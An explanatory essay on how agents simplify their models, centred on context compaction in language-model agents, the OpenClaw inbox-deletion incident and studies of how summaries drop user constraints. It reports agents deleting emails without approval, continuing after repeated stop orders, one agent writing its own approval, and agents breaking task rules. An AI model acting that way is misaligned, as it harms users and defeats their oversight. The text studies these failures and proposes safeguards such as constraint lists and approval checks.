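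The second theorem concerns search. Suppose an agent has 20 possible actions and must find one particular sequence of five, which uses only four of those actions. Random search over all 20 takes 3.2 million attempts on average, while random search over the useful four takes 1,024. But if the reduced set leaves out an action the sequence requires, the search never succeeds.

Khetarpal and colleagues therefore give the omitted actions a small probability instead of none, which applies the distinction between averaging out and deleting to actions. If one of the five steps in the example requires an omitted action, a search with the best probability takes about 50,000 attempts. The agent doesn't know that probability in advance, but their adaptive method needs at most about 35 times as many attempts.

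Researchers tested partial models on a simulated robot arm that had to move colored blocks close together. A language model listed the useful actions and predicted their results. The researchers compared this approach with using the language model to predict the results of any action.

| Number of blocks | Reward with full model | Reward with partial model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| 7 | −0.84 | 0.21 |

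With three blocks, the planner using the partial model finished in five steps on average, while the one using the full model never finished within its ten-step limit. These experiments were small, with four runs per method and four simulated searches per plan.

The partial model did not reduce calls to the language model. With three blocks, it needed about 43, compared with 40 for the full model. With a perfect list of useful actions, the partial model needed about 16, so most of the potential reduction depends on identifying useful actions accurately and with little computation. In a separate test with a perfect simulator, mistakes in the list still led to severe failures when the agent had little time to search.

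### Matching the model to the planner

A value-focused model suits a planner with little capacity if the reward is likely to stay the same and the planner can stay close to policies it has practiced. Board games are a good example, because the rules for winning don't change and the agent can practice as long as its designers allow. A planner that needs to try unfamiliar strategies should gather experience with them or check its predictions in the real environment before relying on those predictions.

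If the reward may change, the designers have to weigh the chance of a change against the loss from keeping more detail. Suppose the delivery robot loses 0.1 per delivery by including vases in its model, and retraining after a change would take 100 deliveries. Over the next 1,000 deliveries, the robot loses 100 by including vases. If it leaves them out and the owner introduces the penalty, it loses 13.8 × 100 = 1,380. The robot should therefore include vases if the chance of the penalty being introduced is more than about 7%.

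When the designers can name the outcomes that might matter, adding a few predictions to a value-focused model is probably the protection that takes the fewest resources. When they can't, reconstructing observations makes more sense, if the agent has capacity to spare and the important details are large enough in its observations for the model to keep them. A partial model is most useful when the agent has many possible actions but can easily tell which are worth considering, and the model should leave some chance of trying the rest.

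## Language-model agents that compress their own history

A delivery robot's designers can decide in advance what its model will leave out, but an agent built on a large language model has to leave things out while it works. The language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, a limit that developers call the *context window* and measure in tokens (words or parts of words). According to Docker's *Managing Context & Compaction*, standing instructions, tool descriptions and the whole message history all count towards the limit. An agent that reads many files or emails eventually fills the window, and its next request fails.

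Most agents avoid this through *context compaction*, in which a language model summarizes the earlier history and the summary replaces it. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that agent programs usually do this when the window is 90–95% full. Inspect, a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), compacts at 90% by default. The personal assistant OpenClaw starts at 75% or earlier, according to its documentation page *Compaction*.

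The summary is a coarse model of the agent's situation, because it merges all the histories that would have produced the same summary. This can be harmless, as when a bank balance stands in for a consumer's past spending. But a summary of a few hundred words will rarely capture everything that matters in a history of 100,000 tokens. Whatever it omits can't guide the agent's later actions unless the agent has stored it elsewhere and looks it up.

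A *side constraint* is a user's standing instruction about how a task may be done, such as waiting for approval. When an agent's summary omits one, the agent has deleted the constraint rather than averaged it out, so it plans as though approval were unnecessary.

### The OpenClaw incident

In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, reported that OpenClaw had cleared out her email without permission. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that can manage a user's email and calendar. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI Alignment director*, it was archiving old mail in some of her other accounts when she asked it to check one more inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to."

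The agent began moving emails to the trash. Willison (2026) reproduces the user's posts and describes a screenshot in which she tells the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m., while it keeps running commands. She finally ran to the Mac mini and shut down its processes.

Yue said that this inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction was lost in the process. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* presents this as the cause, but the evidence is her own account. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* could not verify what happened, and suggests the agent may have gone back to instructions she had given for a small test inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to Yue.

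When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This seems to conflict with the instruction having been lost, but her question had repeated it, so the agent may have just accepted the premise. It is harder to explain why the agent carried on after she ordered it to stop, because those orders were new messages and losing an older one would not have removed them.

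The story also became exaggerated as it spread. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. In its reply to Yue, the agent said it had deleted or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", because the same routine had worked for weeks on the test inbox. If her explanation is right, those weeks were poor evidence of safety because a small inbox would not have filled the context window. The uneventful trips before the Tempe crash were also poor evidence of safety.

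### Repeating the inbox task

The incident prompted a controlled experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and gave an agent tools to list, read and delete them. The agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Its instructions were to go through the whole inbox and suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. When the history passed 100,000 tokens, the same model summarized it with OpenClaw's summarization prompt. A scripted user then told the agent to continue but never approved a deletion.

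| | Before compaction | After compaction | After compaction, with the rule restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an unapproved deletion | 0 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the rule in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions whose summary had dropped the rule (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 whose summary had kept it (8%). In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten emails.

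These 100 sessions are weaker evidence than they seem because they branch from only 20 runs, each of which the researchers continued with five different phrases, such as "keep going". No group continued past 100,000 tokens with its full history, so some deletions might have happened because the agent had reached a later stage of the task. The gap between 37% and 8% still suggests that losing the rule was a large part of the problem.

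Losing the rule does not explain all the deletions, since the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions after the user had restated it. In one session, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time.

### How often summaries drop side constraints

Removing a side constraint changes which ways of reaching the task's goal are acceptable, but not the goal itself. Wang and colleagues sorted these constraints into five types and wrote three examples of each.

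| Type | What it governs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action | what the agent may do | draft emails, but let the user send them |
| Information | what it may read or disclose | keep out of the confidential folder |
| Process | how it reaches a result | search the web before answering |
| Preference | which acceptable option it picks | use metric units |
| Output | the form of its replies | reply only in bullet points |

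They inserted each of the 15 constraints into 50 long histories, making 750 test cases, and did this for three kinds of work: using tools, long research tasks and ordinary chat. Most histories were about 100,000 tokens long. In the standard version, the constraint was in the user's first message and began "For the rest of this session". Another language model judged whether each summary still contained the constraint, and it agreed with a human annotator in all 50 cases that both checked.

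On average, only 17% of the constraints survived. This figure combines very different methods, some of which are shown below.

| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
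| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, kept about half of the constraints on average, although its histories were more than twice as long. The other methods kept about 6%. Including a section for constraints in the prompt helped a lot in the first two kinds of work but not in chat, where even GPT-5.4-mini lost more than 90% of the constraints with that section included.

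The chat histories are also the least realistic. Wang and colleagues made each one by joining about 128 separate conversations on related topics. A summarizer could reasonably assume that an instruction from the first conversation no longer applies, even one that begins "For the rest of this session". At 100,000 tokens, the research histories needed no joining, and the open models still lost most of the constraints in them.

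The researchers also collected 126 constraints from real requests people had written for software changes. No method kept more than 28.6% of these. Keeping only the last five turns preserved 17.5%, far more than in the artificial histories, because agents sometimes restated a constraint as they worked.

### What helps a constraint survive

With the better prompt, gpt-oss-120b kept a larger share of constraints the later they appeared in a tool-use history: 36% from the first message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a constraint is more likely to survive if it is close to the instruction to summarize, which comes at the end.

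Changing the wording of a constraint can help it survive compression a little more often. For the same model and kind of work, a plainly worded constraint survived 24% of the time. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" to 36%. Using both phrases did no better than using one. Repeating a constraint also helped, but most of the gain came within the first ten repetitions, with almost none after thirty. Constraints on process survived least often, and preferences tended to survive most often.

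Shorter histories lose much less when summarized. In tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, up to about 90% of constraints survived. The summaries were almost the same length whatever they summarized, typically a few hundred tokens, so at 100,000 tokens much more had to fit in the same space. On average, the summary was 182 times shorter than the history.

Compacting every 10,000 tokens may not preserve a constraint any better than compacting once at the end. In a history of 100,000 tokens, the agent would compact about ten times. If a constraint has a 90% chance of surviving each time, its chance of surviving all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, compared with 36% for a single compaction at the end. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, not whole sessions, so the real figure for ten could be higher or lower. For example, a constraint may be easier to carry forward from a short summary than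 from a long history.

Saving space is not reason enough to drop these rules. "Don't act until I tell you to" takes up about ten tokens, or a fiftieth of a typical summary, which is very little space compared with the loss it can prevent. The difficulty is recognizing, among hundreds of messages, that this one still applies.

### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues tested compaction with stronger models on longer tasks from three benchmarks. In these, agents reproduce machine-learning research, rebuild a program that they can run but whose code they can't see, or train a small language model. All the agents used the same software, OpenCode. The researchers started compaction at different points, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and compared five compaction methods.

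The token count at which compaction started made no clear difference to the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a window of 400,000, scored 0.38 at reproducing research when it compacted at 160,000 tokens and about 0.60 when it compacted at 260,000 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled enough of its window to compact.

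No method reliably beat an ordinary summary written by the agent's own model, and some methods that discarded more hurt performance substantially. Removing the model's earlier reasoning before summarizing lowered GPT-5.4's score at reproducing research from 0.59 to 0.43, but did not lower the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. The study covered only a few tasks from each benchmark, with two runs per task and setting, so it could easily have missed smaller effects.

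Compaction hardly lowers the newer models' scores, but the summaries lose some of the task's rules. The program-rebuilding task had three rules, stated only once, in the first message: don't copy the original program, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth was missing 1.93, even though the summarization prompt included an instruction to keep constraints that should persist.

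| Model | Rules missing per summary, out of 3 | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Each summary builds on the one before, so a rule that drops out is unlikely to return. Part of the increase in dropped rules may also be due to the mix of models. Claude Opus 4.6 compacted less often than the other two, so the later summaries came disproportionately from models that dropped more rules from the start.

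Salle and colleagues call such benchmarks *compaction-friendly*. The goal never changes, no user adds instructions, and the agent's work is on disk, where it can reread whatever it has forgotten. The rules exist only in the context, and breaking them doesn't lower the usual score.

The researchers therefore rescored the runs on two of the benchmarks, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The ordinary scores stayed within 0.07 of the task average however often the agents compacted their history. The new scores fell from 0.03 below average in runs without compaction to 0.28 below in runs with 32 or more compactions. This drop does not prove that compaction caused the violations, because a longer run has both more compactions and more opportunities to break a rule.

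### What compaction drops in real sessions

In ordinary use, people give instructions as they go, and many of these exist only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues took 44 real coding sessions that included at least one compaction and used a language model to find the constraints that still applied at the time of compaction. It found 269, and another pass checked each against the next summary.

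| Kind of constraint | Dropped |
|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6.2% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 35.9% |
| Scope exclusions (what not to do or touch) | 36.8% |
| All 269 constraints | 19% |

With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5%. The two worst categories switched order, but losses in both were still far higher than for feature requirements.

The summaries in these sessions kept 81% of constraints, compared with 17% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, but the two figures measure different things. The largest group of constraints in the real sessions was feature requirements, which Wang and colleagues don't count as side constraints because removing one changes the goal. Without them, the real summaries kept about 74%. The real constraints also concerned the work in progress, whereas Wang and colleagues inserted theirs into often unrelated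 histories. Most of the compaction models in their tests were also smaller than those people use for coding.

### Why limits disappear before goals

A summary written to help an agent continue its task will favor facts that advance the task. To continue, the agent needs to know what it is building, which files it has changed and what comes next, but not that it should leave one folder alone. Salle and colleagues hypothesize that an agent needs constraints only to continue correctly.

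If an agent is rewarded for progress on the task, a rule about approval doesn't affect its reward unless the reward also accounts for the damage from breaking the rule. The same is true of the vase in the delivery robot's path.

A requirement also leaves traces that a prohibition doesn't. If the user wants a search box, the agent will find the half-built one in the code after compaction. But if the user has said not to touch the login page and the agent obeys, the code will contain no evidence of that instruction, because the page looks the same as one the agent hasn't reached yet.

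This account fits the real sessions well, but they don't rule out other explanations. Users may state prohibitions earlier, more briefly or only once, and Wang and colleagues found that position and repetition affect whether a statement survives compression. A direct test would put the same sentence at the same point in the same history and vary only whether it is part of the agent's goal or a limit on how the agent may reach it.

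### Do agents break the rules they lose?

A missing rule does harm only if it becomes relevant and the agent would have obeyed it. The inbox experiment suggests that both conditions can often hold, but the evidence from longer tasks is weaker.

In 10 of the 12 program-rebuilding runs where Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it did so before any compaction, so compaction can't explain those violations. In 15 of the 21 runs where GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.3-Codex broke a rule, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped that rule. But their summaries dropped most rules most of the time, so this would often happen by chance.

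Salle and colleagues therefore compared what happened after each compaction, using only runs with no earlier violation.

| | Rule dropped | Rule kept |
|---|---|---|
| Program-rebuilding task | broken in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) | broken in 3 of 1,040 cases (0.3%) |
| Real coding sessions, where the rule came up again | broken in 7 of 24 cases (29%) | broken in 26 of 137 cases (19%) |

The second row covers the real sessions, with no such filter for earlier violations. In both settings, agents violated dropped constraints more often, but either difference could be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints in the real sessions never came up again, so losing them did no visible harm. Agents violated none of the six dropped scope exclusions that came up.

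The inbox task may have a much higher rate because the forbidden act was the obvious next step. An agent that has listed emails to delete has little left to do except delete them, while an agent rebuilding a program can often finish without the internet, whether or not it remembers the rule against using it.

### When the full history is worse

Compaction would be useful even with an unlimited context window. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* gives two reasons to compact: to stay within the window, and to keep the context small, because response quality falls as a conversation grows. Salle and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that clearing old tool results alone improved its agents' performance by 29% on an internal search test.

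Wang and colleagues also found that models often overlook rules that are still in their context. They gave gpt-oss-120b different versions of the same history and asked it to choose between two responses, one of which broke the constraint. The table shows how often it chose correctly, with the last two rows averaged over the compaction methods.

| What the model could see | Tool use | Research | Chat |
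|---|---|---|---|
| Full history without the constraint | 46% | 49% | 51% |
| Full history with the constraint at the start | 65% | 71% | 59% |
| Summary only | 54% | 54% | 54% |
| Summary followed by a separate list of constraints | 96% | 96% | 93% |

With only two options, a model without information about the constraint would be right about half the time. Giving the model the full history improves on this by much less than one might expect, and giving it a short summary followed by a list of constraints works far better.

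However, the comparison changes two things at once. The summary shortens what the model has to read, and the list puts the constraint beside the question instead of at the start. A full history with the same list at the end might work just as well. In either case, the useful step is to store the rules separately instead of relying on the model to find them in a long record.

### Storing constraints separately

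The lists in the last row came from an extractor that Wang and colleagues designed. A small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks each user message as it arrives for an instruction that would still apply if the user asked about something unrelated several turns later. If it finds one, it adds a one-sentence version to the list. After each compaction, the software attaches the list to the end of the summary, so the summarizer cannot drop it.

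The extractor kept 90% of constraints in chat, 94% in tool use and 95% in research. Adding an instruction to the summarization prompt to preserve constraints helped much less, raising retention in chat from 1% to 25% for one model and from 3% to 38% for another. The extractor takes little computation because it skips tool results and the agent's own work. It needed 0.03 seconds for a research history with one user message, and at most 13 seconds for the chat histories, which averaged 257 user messages.

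It did worst on constraints on actions, which are often the most important, and missed 17% of these in chat. It also adds rules but has no step for removing those the user has withdrawn, so an agent could keep waiting for approval after the user has told it to go ahead. The retention figures count only missed constraints, so a list that also contained many one-off instructions would score just as well.

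### Keeping the originals

An agent can also save its full history to disk and look things up when it needs them. Storing the history takes few resources, but rereading it takes time and fills the context window again. In tests by Salle and colleagues, this method did not improve any model's scores, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score at reproducing research fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

Looking things up just in time works in a maze because a planner notices when its imagined route runs into a wall. An agent with no trace of the instruction to wait gets no such signal, so it has no reason to search its old messages for one. Saved originals therefore help more with facts the agent knows it lacks, such as an error message or the exact name of a file, than with forgotten instructions, unless the agent's software makes it search for relevant instructions before certain acts.

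OpenClaw's documentation, as of November 2026, describes a mixture of these approaches. The full conversation stays on disk. The summarizer reads at most about 40,000 tokens of the older history. If the older history is longer than that, a quarter of the space goes to the user's older messages, "which carry the asks, decisions and corrections". The space can still run out, and older details and pending requests may then disappear from what the model sees, according to the documentation. It does not report how often constraints survive this process.

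### Checking before irreversible acts

Both approaches help make the rule available to the model, but in 13 of 100 inbox sessions the model deleted emails just after the user had restated the rule. A stricter design puts the check in the software around the model, so that the delete tool cannot run until the user has approved a specific list of emails, whatever the model has retained or concluded. The tool in the inbox experiment had no such check, which would have prevented all the deletions because the scripted user never approved any. This follows from the design, and neither study tested how well such a check works with real people.

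The main drawback of asking for approval is that it interrupts the user. Suppose each request does 1 unit of harm and wrongly clearing an inbox does 500. Asking is then worthwhile if the chance that the user would object is above 1 in 500. An agent that has just compacted its history should rarely be confident that the chance is lower than that, because 15 of the 20 summaries in the inbox experiment had lost the rule. But the agent should ask once, with a complete list. Asking separately about each of 300 emails would do 300 units of harm, and the user would probably stop reading the requests after approving the first 50.

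The check should cover only acts that are hard to undo, because some users want no interruptions. One of the 15 constraints Wang and colleagues tested was an instruction not to ask before running commands. Making acts reversible is often easier. If the agent can only move emails to the trash, and can't empty it, the user has time to notice a mistake.

### Matching effort to the task

Designers can also reduce the computation spent on compaction by having a smaller model write the summaries, but the result depends on the agent that uses them. When Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced research about as well as before, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. Haiku and Opus both come from Anthropic, which might explain the difference, but a developer would still have to test each pairing before relying on it.

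Some of GPT-5.3-Codex's runs compacted their history far more often than others, and Salle and colleagues found that these runs spent most of their time repeating the same tests and rereading the same files. The repetition filled the context window with text that added little, and each extra compaction was another chance to lose a rule.

A sensible policy would put little effort into routine steps and more into steps where a mistake would be serious. An ordinary summary could be enough for an agent that only reads documents, but an agent that can delete files or send messages could have a second model compare each summary with the user's messages. If this check costs $1 and a lost rule would cause a $500 loss, the check is worth running when it catches a harmful omission more than once in 500 compactions. The evidence for such a policy is indirect, because Salle and colleagues kept each model's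 reasoning effort fixed regardless of the task's difficulty or risk.
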